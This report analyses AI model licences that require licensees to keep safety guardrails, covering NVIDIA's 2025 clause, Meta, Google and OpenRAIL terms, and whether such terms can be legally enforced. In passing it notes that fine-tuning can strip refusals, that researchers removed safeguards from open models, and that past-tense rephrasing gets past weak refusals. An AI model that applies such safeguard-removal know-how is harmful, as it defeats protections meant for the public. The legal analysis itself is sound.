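In January 2025 the chip maker NVIDIA added a preservation term to the licence for some of its AI models. It softened the term in October, and by December it was releasing models under a new licence that omitted the term. Few other developers have included such a term. Most either forbid certain uses or impose no ethical conditions.

### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

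The June 14, 2024 version of the NVIDIA Open Model License does not require licensees to keep safeguards. NVIDIA "encourages" them to reduce bias and harm, and prohibits unlawful uses such as illegal surveillance. A licensee could retrain the model to refuse nothing and keep the licence, as long as they did nothing illegal with the result.

Under the January 6, 2025 version of NVIDIA's model licence, licensees lose their rights if they "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" any technical limitation, safety guardrail, "associated safety guardrail hyperparameter", encryption or other security mechanism in the model. (A hyperparameter is a setting that a person chooses, such as the confidence score at which a filter blocks a picture.) The rights end automatically, so NVIDIA does not have to send a notice, and the licensee gets no time to fix the breach. Ehmke's Hippocratic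 License allows 30 days.

The clause came with Cosmos, a family of models that generate video for developers of robots and similar machines. The download page lists a separate package, Cosmos Guardrail, as the model's safety guardrail. According to NVIDIA's description (2025), the package combines a language model that screens prompts, a list of blocked keywords, a classifier that checks frames of the finished video, and a filter that blurs faces. It accepts the prompt "A dog is playing with a ball" and blocks "A man wearing only socks".

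The safeguard NVIDIA most clearly had in mind was therefore an external filter. Some licensees would have an innocent reason to switch it off, which is to free memory on their graphics card. NVIDIA says the filter uses about 17 gigabytes, although the company also provides a way to move it off the card.

NVIDIA's version of April 28, 2025 kept the clause word for word.

### Retraining and accidental loss

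"Remove", "bypass" and "disable" describe things a person does to part of a system, so they fit a filter much better than a trained tendency. If a model refuses 480 of 500 harmful requests before retraining and 280 afterwards, its refusals are plainly less effective, but it would be odd to say that someone has removed or disabled them, since the model still refuses more than half the time. "Reduce the efficacy of" describes a result, so it applies to any technique that produces that result, including retraining.

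NVIDIA's clause probably protects trained refusals. It covers guardrails "contained in the Model", and NVIDIA defines "Model" to include "learnt weights", so the phrase fits a refusal in the weights at least as well as a filter in a separate download. The clause also uses the term "technical limitation", which is broader still. A licensee could argue that a trained refusal is not a guardrail, because encryption and authentication, which appear in the same list, are separate mechanisms, and courts often interpret a general term in the light of its neighbours. The Cosmos guardrail was also a separate package. NVIDIA could have removed the doubt by adding "trained refusal behaviour" to the list.

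Accidental loss also counts, because the clause does not mention intent. The clause also sets no tolerance, so on a literal reading, a licensee whose model goes from 480 refusals to 479 has lost the licence, even though a difference that small may be chance.

A lot of ordinary work would breach this clause. If NVIDIA's models behave like those in Cao's experiments, a company that trained one on general instructions would almost always breach it. The company might then sell the product for months without knowing it had lost its licence.

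A laboratory that weakened a guardrail to study it would lose its rights too. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* cites a study of seven major developers, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its use policy.

The clause has another gap because it protects guardrails in "the Model" without mentioning derivatives. A licensee could retrain a copy and argue that the guardrail in the original still works. The argument is not very persuasive, since it would leave the clause with little effect, but better drafting would have prevented it. A separate licence, NVIDIA's Community Model License (2025), protects guardrails in "the NVIDIA Models or Derivative Models". It defines derivatives to include models trained on an NVIDIA model's outputs. Anyone who breaches the licence must stop using the models and destroy every copy.

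The Open Model License also does little to ensure that its guardrail clause reaches later users. Anyone who distributes the original model must include the licence, but they may release a derivative under "additional or different license terms". If those terms do not mention guardrails, the next person could weaken a guardrail without having seen NVIDIA's clause. The opening of NVIDIA's licence is meant to bind anyone who uses a derivative, but that is little help if the derivative comes with a different licence.

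### The October 2025 exception

NVIDIA's version of October 24, 2025 calls each protected mechanism a "Guardrail". It excuses a licensee who has "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". This is the equivalent-safeguard criterion from the previous section, and it makes accidental loss much less risky for licensees. A company that already runs a good filter on every request and answer may still comply when fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, even if it never notices the change.

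The exception less clearly covers the hospital toxicologist, whose model discusses lethal doses. Suppose the hospital admits only licensed doctors to the service. NVIDIA's definition of a guardrail includes an "authentication mechanism", so the hospital's login system counts as one, and it is appropriate for the use case. But it must also be "substantially similar" to the refusal it replaces. The hospital would argue that it is, because both stop a stranger from getting the information. NVIDIA could argue that it isn't, because they do so by completely different means. The licence provides no test for settling this and names nobody to decide it.

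A company might also rely on a filter while it runs a retrained model on its own servers, and later publish the weights without the filter. The safest reading is that the filter no longer excuses the company once the weights are published, but the clause is not explicit about this.

NVIDIA has also summarised the clause in a way that changes its scope. Under the condensed licence on the *Cosmos-Reason2-2B* page, licensees lose their rights if they "bypass or disable" a guardrail without a similar replacement. This version omits "reduce the efficacy of", the words that most clearly apply to retraining, so someone who read only the condensed text would have little reason to test whether fine-tuning had weakened a guardrail.

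### How NVIDIA dropped the clause

NVIDIA's Nemotron Open Model License, dated December 15, 2025, covers language models. It has no guardrail clause and omits the earlier requirement to follow the company's ethics terms. The licence is irrevocable unless the licensee sues someone claiming that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright. A licensee can therefore train a Nemotron model to answer every harmful request and keep the licence.

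NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement (2026), released on April 2, uses almost the same text. The older licence let NVIDIA change the terms to comply with new legal requirements, and licensees had to accept the change or stop using the model. The new texts don't give NVIDIA this power, so it could bring the guardrail clause back only for later releases.

Even careful readers could have trouble telling which licence applied to a model. When NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026, VentureBeat's *Nvidia's new open weights Nemotron 3 Super* told business users that the model came under the Open Model License and warned them about its guardrail clause. But NVIDIA's page for the model (2026) lists the Nemotron licence, which has no such clause.

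In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced that NVIDIA would use its OpenMDW-1.1 licence for future releases of four model families. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) gives the full text of the licence, which allows recipients to deal in the model "without restriction" and requires people who redistribute it only to keep the licence and the notices of origin.

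NVIDIA's stated reasons for adopting OpenMDW concern convenience. Kari Briski, the company's vice president for generative AI, described it in the announcement as a "simpler, more consistent standard". NVIDIA's *What is OpenMDW and how does it help physical AI teams* (2026) adds that it reduces administrative friction. Neither source explains why the guardrail clause was dropped.

One possible reason is that the clause suited a video generator with a separate filter much better than language models that customers are supposed to retrain. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes Nemotron as something businesses can "self-host, inspect and retrain on their own data", and NVIDIA publishes training recipes. A licence that an ordinary fine-tuning run could end would be a serious drawback for those customers. NVIDIA now also offers a separate safety model, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which checks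 text and images in 12 languages. Customers can add it as a guardrail, but the licence does not require them to.

The old clause still covers some models. In August 2026, NVIDIA's open-source page still listed the Open Model License, alongside Apache 2.0, for its robotics, biology and weather models. Trained refusals probably matter little in most of these, since a weather model, for example, gets few if any requests that call for refusal. Earlier models in the families that moved to OpenMDW do not switch automatically, so the change alone does not release people still using the first Cosmos models from the clause.

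### What other licences protect

OpenRAIL is a family of licences that grew out of the RAIL proposal. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenRAIL licence as allowing unlimited use, modification and distribution, provided that people obey its list of forbidden uses and pass the list on. For example, the version for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, forbids using the model to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Like the original RAIL licence, it does not require anyone to keep a model's refusals.

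Klyman distinguishes acceptable use policies, which govern what users do, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model does and which developers put into effect through training or filters. The two can overlap heavily. Klyman notes that the risks Meta tried to train out of Llama 2 closely match the uses its licence prohibited. OpenRAIL requires people to pass on the rules for users, but leaves them free to undo the training that made a model follow similar rules.

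Meta's September 2024 use policy for Llama 3.2 comes closer to a preservation term. It prohibits people from intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. The word "intentionally" protects a careful company whose fine-tuning happens to weaken refusals, a protection that NVIDIA's 2025 wording lacked. But Meta would have to show intent, which is seldom evident from the finished weights. The prohibition also appears in a list of things that people may not use Llama to do, so a licensee could argue that retraining Llama is changing the model, not using it to circumvent anything. That reading seems strained, but a separate clause about modification would have ruled it out.

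Google's 2024 policy for its Gemma models prohibits attempts to override or circumvent safety filters, and prohibits deliberately causing Gemma or a derivative to break the policy. The term "safety filters" describes trained refusals awkwardly. The second prohibition would apply more naturally to somebody who retrained Gemma to produce forbidden content, but perhaps not to the toxicologist. In April 2026, Google released the next generation, Gemma 4, under Apache 2.0, which contains neither prohibition.

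Black Forest Labs took a different approach in its 2025 non-commercial licence for FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model. Users must either run content filters or have a person review the images. The safeguard doesn't have to be the one that came with the model, so a licensee can retrain the model as long as the filter or human review remains effective. This approach works for images because someone can inspect them before publication. A busy chatbot produces too many answers for human review, so its operator would have to depend on a filter.

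The licences of many leading open-weight models contain no ethical conditions. OpenAI released gpt-oss and Alibaba released Qwen3-8B under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. The researchers who stripped the safeguards from gpt-oss and Qwen3-8B in the experiments described earlier needed no permission beyond the licence. Apache 2.0 does require people who distribute a modified version to mark the files they changed, so a retrained weights file should carry a notice, but the notice need not mention refusals. Dolan points out that OpenMDW does not require changed files to be marked.

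The table below compares the wording of these licences. The answers about retraining and accidents concern the loss of trained refusals.

| Licence | What it protects | What breaks that protection | Does retraining count? | Do accidents count? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Open Model License, June 2024 | No safeguard | Not applicable | No | No | Nothing |
| NVIDIA Open Model License, January and April 2025 | Guardrails and other technical limits in the model | Bypassing, disabling or weakening them | Probably | Yes | All rights end |
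| NVIDIA Open Model License, October 2025 | The guardrails or a similar replacement | Weakening them without a replacement | Probably | Yes, without a replacement | All rights end |
| NVIDIA Community Model License, 2025 | Guardrails in the model and its derivatives | Bypassing, disabling or weakening them | Probably | Yes | All rights end, and the licensee must destroy all copies |
| Llama 3.2 use policy, 2024 | Safety measures | Intentionally circumventing or removing them | Arguably | No | Meta may end the licence |
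| Gemma use policy, 2024 | Safety filters | Attempting to override or circumvent them | Arguably | Probably not | Google may end the licence |
| FLUX.1 Kontext licence, 2025 | The use of filters or human review | Running the model with neither | No | No | Nothing, if filtering or review continues |
| OpenRAIL | A list of forbidden uses | A forbidden use, or failure to pass on the list | No | No | Nothing, if the licensee obeys and passes on the list |
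| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, 2026; OpenMDW; MIT; Apache 2.0 | No safeguard | Not applicable | No | No | Nothing |

### The 2024 survey and the trend since

McDuff and colleagues published the most systematic study of licence clauses in 2024, before NVIDIA added its guardrail clause. Some of the researchers had helped create RAIL licences. The team collected 77 clauses from seven licences, including two OpenRAIL licences and the Llama 2 licence, and sorted them into 22 types. Almost all the licences had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Most covered privacy, and some restricted medical or military uses.

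None of the 22 types forbids removing or weakening a safeguard. The closest is a Llama 2 term that requires licensees to tell end users about an AI system's known dangers. A licensee who knew that retraining had weakened a model's refusals might have to disclose this, but would not have to restore them. All seven licences in the survey did, however, require people to include the original restrictions when they passed a model on.

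On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the number of repositories under RAIL licences, which restrict use, rose from 209 in September 2022 to 41,700 in January 2024. That was 24% of all repositories with a licence, second only to Apache at 38%. Image generators accounted for much of the growth, because Stable Diffusion used such a licence and people built many models from it. By number of downloads, RAIL came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

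Since then, several developers have moved towards permissive licences. In 2026, Dolan, head of legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, said that most providers of open models relied on MIT or Apache licences, according to *NVIDIA Lends Support to OpenMDW Licensing Framework for AI Models*. The American developer Arcee AI moved its Trinity models to OpenMDW. Customers may retrain them and use them commercially with "no field-of-use restrictions", according to Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW 1.1*.

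Developers who want the label "open source" have a further reason to avoid preservation terms. In August 2026, Dolan asked the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, to approve OpenMDW-1.1. The OSI's criteria require a licence to permit modified versions and not to discriminate against fields of endeavour. A licence that bans weakening refusals would probably fail the first criterion because it prohibits one kind of modification, and a licence that lists forbidden uses would probably fail the second.

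The extent of the shift is unclear. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), published on the OpenMDW project's site, reports 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers by the end of August 2026, with 30 of the groups from NVIDIA. This is far fewer than the tens of thousands of RAIL repositories in 2024, but the two counts measure different things. McDuff and colleagues counted every repository, including thousands of minor variants, while the OpenMDW count excludes copies and conversions made by other people. It also excludes models under MIT or Apache licences, which would be needed to measure the whole trend.

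## Whether a licence legally binds someone who retrains the weights

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model whose licence forbids weakening its refusals, retrains it until it refuses almost nothing, and publishes the result. To win a copyright case, the developer would have to establish five points:

1. Copyright, or a similar right, covers the weights.
2. Retraining or sharing the weights requires the developer's permission.
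3. That permission depended on keeping the safeguard.
4. The company failed to keep it.
5. A court can order something useful.

If copyright does not cover the weights, the developer can rely on contract law, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, consider both copyright and contract claims doubtful in the United States. At the time, they knew of no developer that had sued over a responsible-use term, although people had clearly broken such terms. San Francisco's City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued website owners for using modified open models to make intimate images of people without their consent.

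### Whether weights have an author

American copyright protects only what human authors create. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, because the person says what they want and the machine determines how it is produced. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights, since a developer chooses the data and the training method but a program sets the billions of numbers. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, the Supreme Court left the Copyright Office's position standing in March 2026 when it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. That case concerned a machine-made picture, though, and declining to hear a case sets no precedent.

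Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, regardless of how they are written down. Weights arguably fall under this exclusion, because they determine how a computer turns inputs into outputs.

The developer's best reply is to compare the weights with object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Most people can't read object code either, yet American courts treat copying it as infringement. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code, unlike weights, is a translation of a program that somebody wrote. A developer might do better by pointing to the model's refusals, since people decide which requests it should decline and often write the examples. But Henderson and Lemley consider a similar case, in which researchers train a model to hold a political viewpoint, and conclude that human control is no more direct there than in prompting.

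The developer could instead claim copyright in the training dataset as a compilation. American law protects a compilation only if choosing its contents took some creativity, and collecting whatever is available on the internet takes very little. Copyright is more likely to protect the program code in a release, but users can usually load the weights with other software. A licensee who removes an external filter also stops copying its code, so copyright in that code gives the developer little power over them.

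*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that the European Union's database right could cover weights, because the right rewards investment and requires no author. This is plausible but far from certain. The right protects collections of items that people can retrieve separately, and a single weight means nothing on its own. A court might also object that training creates the weights rather than collecting them.

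The UK's 1988 copyright act treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work as its author. A developer could claim to be that person, but would still have to persuade a court that a file of weights is a kind of work the act protects.

### What courts in London and Munich decided

Two European rulings of November 2025 considered what weights contain. In both cases, the claimants held rights in works that a developer had used for training, so neither court had to decide whether a developer has rights in its own weights.

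Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and dropping them also ended its database claim. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures. The High Court held that it was not, because the weights do not store the pictures. The judge called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). A licensee might cite this as evidence that weights have no author, but the judge was deciding whether the model was an infringing copy.

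Another part of the ruling could help developers. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, offering the weights for download amounted to "importation" when people in the UK then downloaded them. If a developer held copyright in its weights, someone who offered British users an unlicensed retrained copy from a server abroad could be importing an infringing copy. The developer would also have to show that this person had reason to know the copy was infringing.

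In December 2025, Getty won permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

In the Munich case, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a reproduction of them. Germany's exception for text and data mining did not excuse this, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. OpenAI has appealed. In July 2026 the same court largely ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno, and found that storing protected songs in a model infringes copyright. That judgment is not yet final, according to CMS.

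The London and Munich rulings are easier to reconcile than they look because the Munich court found that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures.

The Munich approach suggests an odd strategy, which Henderson and Lemley consider under American law. A developer could write a text, train the model to memorise it, and argue that anyone who copies the weights also copies the text. This might work in Munich, but in London the developer would have to show that the weights stored the text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would try this strategy, because the argument would help authors who say that AI models contain copies of their books.

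### Whether retraining needs permission

If copyright does cover the weights, ordinary fine-tuning almost certainly needs permission, because the licensee copies the whole file, changes some of it and shares the result. American courts ask whether a derivative work is substantially similar to the original. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, between 69% and 85% of the weights barely changed, so the similarity would be hard to deny.

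An add-on file is a harder case because it may contain none of the original weights. Someone who publishes only the add-on may be sharing nothing that belongs to the developer. The developer would then have to base its complaint on the copy of the original model used to train the add-on. A student model trained on the original's answers is even further removed from the original. Developers generally claim no copyright in those answers, and Henderson and Lemley think they could not under current American law.

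An American licensee could also argue that retraining is fair use, an exception for some unlicensed copying. Henderson and Lemley think training a new model on an older one's outputs or weights resembles the "transformative" use that AI companies say they make of other people's web pages. They expect courts to be less sympathetic to someone who simply copies a model, and a version that differs only in its refusals is close to a plain copy.

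### Conditions and promises

American law distinguishes between the conditions of a licence and the promises within it, which lawyers call covenants. If keeping a safeguard is a condition, a licensee who weakens the safeguard has no permission to copy and infringes copyright. If it is a covenant, the permission continues and the licensee has only broken a contract.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) involved free software for controlling model trains. A company used files from the software in its own product but left out the authors' names and other notices that the licence required. The company argued that these terms were only promises, but the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that they were conditions because the licence allowed people to modify and distribute the files "provided that" they met its terms.

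*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) limited what a condition can cover. MDY sold a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, which Blizzard's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, held that players who used the bot broke a promise but did not infringe copyright. For infringement, the forbidden act must be linked to a right that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or adapting the work. A computer copies a program into its memory whenever the program runs, but the court did not accept this as the link, because a company could then turn anything it disliked into infringement by banning it in the licence.

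NVIDIA's 2025 guardrail clause ended a licensee's rights automatically, so it reads more like a condition than a promise. Whether it would pass the test in *MDY* depends on how the licensee weakened the guardrail. Retraining produces an altered copy of the weights, which is close to making an adaptation, something the copyright owner has the right to control. Switching off a filter by changing a setting alters no protected work and resembles using the bot in *MDY*. The copyright claim is therefore stronger against retraining, even though the clause's wording fits switching off a filter better, as the previous section explained.

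A drafter who wants a condition should therefore tie it to copying or sharing. "You may distribute a Derivative provided that it passes the Test" is safer than "You agree to keep the safeguards". But *Jacobsen* and *MDY* both involved copyrighted software. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, people don't need the developer's permission to copy them, so withdrawing that permission has no effect.

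### Relying on a contract

A contract requires an agreement. American courts readily find one when a person clicks "accept" next to clearly visible terms, as Meta requires before anyone can download Llama from its official pages. Many other copies of open-weight models come from sites where users don't have to accept any terms.

Even a clear agreement to the licence may not be enforceable. The US Copyright Act overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. This rule, called preemption, can apply even when copyright does not protect the material, because Congress left some things free for everyone to copy.

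Courts disagree about how far preemption limits contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced the terms that came with a database, reasoning that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the parties to it. The Second Circuit took a stricter view in 2022, when it rejected the lyrics website Genius's claim that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court found that its contract claim was just an attempt to control copying. In 2024 a federal judge in California went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, rejecting X's claims over data that Bright Data had collected from its social media site. The judge found that X was using mass terms to build a private copyright system.

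Henderson and Lemley think that terms on responsible use have a better chance of being enforced than terms against competition, because responsible-use terms protect the public. However, a preservation term is more vulnerable to preemption than an ordinary use restriction, because it limits how people may modify a model and so comes close to copyright's right to control adaptations. That same closeness would help the developer under *MDY*.

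The table shows how three kinds of terms would probably fare in an American court.

| Term | As a condition, if copyright covers the weights | As a promise, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use the model to plan violence | Weak, because it concerns use and not copying | Fairly strong, because it protects the public |
| Do not release a version with weaker refusals | Strong, because it limits adapting and sharing | Exposed, because it resembles a right to control adaptations |
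| Test each version before release and publish the score | Fairly strong, if permission to share depends on it | Fairly strong, because copyright includes no duty to test |

The lawsuit against Vizio offers some support for the last row. The Software Freedom Conservancy's claim in that case concerns a duty to act, by handing over source code, and it survived a preemption argument. A developer unsure whether copyright covers its weights would therefore do well to require a test as well as forbid the loss of refusals.

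### People who never agreed

Copyright binds even people who have never seen the licence, whereas a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose Ana accepts a developer's terms, downloads its model and posts a copy online without the licence. Ben downloads that copy and retrains it to remove its refusals. If copyright covers the weights, Ben is infringing it, because Ana had no right to let him do this. If the developer has only a contract, it can sue Ana for leaving out the terms, but it has no contract claim against Ben, who never agreed to them.

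A pass-on term is meant to prevent this by requiring Ana to put the same terms in her own licence. If she does, and Ben accepts them, he has made a promise too. But the promise may be to Ana, who might have no interest in enforcing it.

The OpenRAIL licence for models requires people who pass on a model to include its use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own terms. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell points out that this doesn't oblige them to enforce the restrictions, and that the licence doesn't identify who may enforce them. Another clause requires distributors to make their users "comply" with the restrictions, but doesn't say that users must "agree" to them, the word that would signal a contract to a lawyer.

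Mitchell imagines that BigScience, the research project behind the licence, releases a model, a company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass a person online. Mitchell could not tell from the licence whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing. The Vizio case raises a similar question about who can sue, since the Conservancy is trying to enforce a licence it neither wrote nor granted.

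Mitchell also describes a stronger licence that could clearly require every user to agree to the restrictions, make distributors enforce them and report suspected violations, and let people harmed by a violation sue. A preservation term could include most of these provisions. Letting victims sue would be especially useful, because they have a stronger reason to go to court than a developer that gave its model away.

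None of these changes would bind Ben if Ana left out the licence. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. They mention American cases in which restrictions attached to software bound later users, but doubt that this would work for models in which the developer owns nothing.

### Whether retraining counts as circumvention

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids getting around certain technical protections for copyrighted works. If a trained refusal counted as such a protection, removing it could be unlawful even for someone who never accepted a licence.

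The law covers access controls and copy controls. Access controls, such as passwords and encryption, prevent people from reaching a work, and the law prohibits both breaking them and supplying tools to break them. Copy controls limit what people can do with a work they can already reach, and the law prohibits only supplying tools to break them.

A trained refusal fits neither description well. It doesn't stop anyone who holds the weights from opening, copying or changing the whole file, and a refusal to explain how to make nerve gas doesn't protect a copyrighted work.

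The argument is a little better for a model that has memorised a novel and refuses to recite it, because the refusal then blocks access to a protected text. Henderson and Lemley still expect the argument to fail. Such refusals are so weak that users can get past them by rephrasing a request in the past tense, and ordinary fine-tuning can disable them by accident. The developer would also have to admit that its model stores novels.

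In 2024, researchers who test AI systems asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the DMCA. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Office concluded that bypassing guardrails, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention, so the researchers needed no exemption. This should reassure someone who removes a model's refusals in order to study them, but a court could disagree with the Office, and the researchers would then have no exemption to rely on.

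The access control in *MDY* was more convincing. The Ninth Circuit held that MDY had violated the DMCA because its bot evaded Warden, a program that Blizzard used to detect bots and keep them out of the live game. A model that a company runs on its own servers behind a login has a comparable barrier, but a downloaded file of weights does not.

Henderson and Lemley reach a similar conclusion about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Supreme Court decided in 2021 that people do not break this law merely by misusing something they were allowed to access, and someone who removes a filter from a downloaded model already had access to all of it.

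### What a court could do

Even with a valid licence, the developer has to prove that the safeguard became weaker. If the licence contains no agreed test, each side can choose test requests that favour its own case. The developer also has to find out who retrained the model, which may be impossible if it appeared under an invented username.

In a contract case, the usual remedy is money to cover the claimant's loss. A developer that gave its model away may have lost almost nothing when somebody else's copy became more dangerous, because the harm falls on other people. An order to stop distributing the model would be more useful, but it would not bring back copies already downloaded. In 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of Llama, but according to Henderson and Lemley, it eventually gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices.

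A court's order may also apply only within its own country. In the Munich case, the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. A similar order against a retrained model would not cover copies on servers in other countries.

Developers have their own reasons to avoid suing over their licences. Many trained their models on websites whose terms prohibited it. If they persuaded a judge to enforce licence terms strictly, website owners could use the ruling against them. Other licensees would learn that the terms were unenforceable if the developers lost.

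A developer's strongest case would probably be a contract claim against a large company in the Seventh Circuit, which decided *ProCD*. The company would have accepted the terms on the official download page, deliberately removed the model's refusals, seen the model fail the licence's test, and sold it anyway. The company's own records would prove the breach, and the developer could ask for an order to stop the sales. Henderson and Lemley accept that some narrow terms could be enforceable against a person who actually agreed to them, particularly in that circuit.

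Such a company might never let the dispute get that far. Mitchell thinks a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well against people who read the terms and have something to lose. It has much less effect on an anonymous user who finds a copy without a licence, retrains it at home and has no money to pay damages.

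## A law that makes licences preserve a safeguard: California's AI Transparency Act

For about two months in 2026, California law required some developers of AI image, video or audio generators to include a licence term preserving the generator's ability to mark its output as AI-made. Several open-source companies objected that developers cannot revoke an open licence. On September 30, the state replaced the compulsory term with duties that fall more directly on the people who modify a system.

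### A safeguard that is easy to test

The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires a "latent disclosure", a mark that software can read but a viewer doesn't notice. The mark contains the names of the developer and system, the system's version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, or links to a page with these details. The Act does not cover text. The mark is a mild ethical constraint, since the system can still make a fake photograph and the mark only makes it harder to pass off as real.

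Checking for a mark is much simpler than testing refusals. Each developer must offer a free public tool that reads its marks, so anyone with a copy of a modified model can generate a few pictures and upload them to the tool to see whether they still carry the mark.

The tester needs the model, though, because an unmarked picture found online is poor evidence that somebody modified the system that made it. Screenshots, compression and ordinary editing programs can strip a watermark fairly easily, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

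### The compulsory term

From August 2, 2026, a developer that licensed its system to others had to "require by contract that the licensee maintain the system's capability" to add the mark. A developer that learned a licensee had removed this capability had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee then had to stop using the system, and government lawyers could ask a court to order this.

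The statutory duty to stop was stronger in one respect than a developer's own preservation term, because it did not depend on copyright. If copyright does not cover the weights, withdrawing permission under such a term may have no effect, as the previous section explained.

The wording was weaker because a licensee who left the marking code in place but switched it off could argue that the system was still capable of marking.

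The Act also did not require licences to make licensees pass the term on to anyone they licensed the system to. It applied only to developers whose systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users, which The Build, a technology blog, estimated to be perhaps a dozen companies. A small licensee could therefore keep the marking, as it had agreed to, and still license the system to someone without requiring them to keep it.

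### What SB 1000 changed

Senate Bill 1000 took effect on September 30, 2026, the day of its enactment. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, no longer requires licences to contain a term about marking. It sets out a procedure instead:

1. When a developer grants a licence, it tells the licensee what the Act requires of them.
2. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice.
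3. A licensee who receives the notice must repair the system or stop using and sharing it, including any copy or modified version. The licensee has 96 hours to report which of these they did.
4. If no report arrives, or the report shows that the licensee did neither, the developer reports the licensee to the state's Attorney General.

The developer does not have to monitor its licensees. A licensee whose fine-tuning accidentally broke the marking gets a chance to repair it, which NVIDIA's 2025 guardrail clause did not provide.

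The duty to stop in step 3 falls on a licensee who "receives a notice". If the developer chooses in step 2 to end the licence without sending one, the licensee loses permission but may have no duty under this procedure to stop. A notice therefore probably binds the licensee more firmly than ending the licence does, although it seems the gentler option.

SB 1000 also removed the one-million-user threshold. The Act now applies to any person who creates, codes or otherwise produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). It exempts certain video games and, until 2029, assistive technology for people with disabilities.

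Someone who fine-tunes an image model and publishes the result probably now counts as a developer under the Act. If so, they must mark their pictures whether or not they accepted a licence, and must tell their own licensees about the law. These duties would have much the same effect as a pass-on term. They would also apply to people like Ben in the previous section, who downloaded a copy that had lost its licence, provided they publish what they make.

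In August, WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video and supports marking, proposed extending the compulsory term. Systems that make minor changes, such as cropping, to a picture that already has a mark would have had to update the mark and preserve a link to the original mark. The final text dropped the compulsory term.

### The dispute over irrevocable licences

In June 2026, while the bill was still before the legislature, the draft required developers to end the licence of any identifiable licensee who modified a system so that it no longer complied. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, joined a coalition with Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs that opposed this requirement. The coalition argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that programmers can build on each other's work without fear of losing it. It also considered revocation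 unnecessary, because the law would apply directly to people who modified and deployed a system.

Bradley Kühn (2026) rejected this in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. Kühn works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, the nonprofit that sued Vizio, so has no obvious reason to weaken open licences.

Kühn argues that permissive licences such as MIT let people add terms. A developer could therefore release a model under the MIT licence with an extra term about marking. This is correct, but users expect the MIT licence to let them modify the model freely, and the extra term would restrict that.

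The argument also does not help a developer that had already released its model under Apache 2.0. A licensee who removes the marking breaks none of Apache's conditions, so the coalition was right that the developer has no contractual ground for ending the licence.

Kühn argues that the GPL, a copyleft licence, already provides for a conflict with Californian law. Although the licence is described as "irrevocable", it ends for anyone who violates its terms. Under section 12 of version 3, a person who cannot satisfy both the GPL and another legal obligation "may not convey it at all", meaning they may not distribute the program.

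It does, but only by stopping distribution. In Kühn's own example, everyone from the original company down to its licensees would have to stop sharing the system. This outcome supports the coalition's fear that the law would disrupt open releases. Removing a mark also doesn't breach the GPL, so the person who removed it would not automatically lose their rights under that licence.

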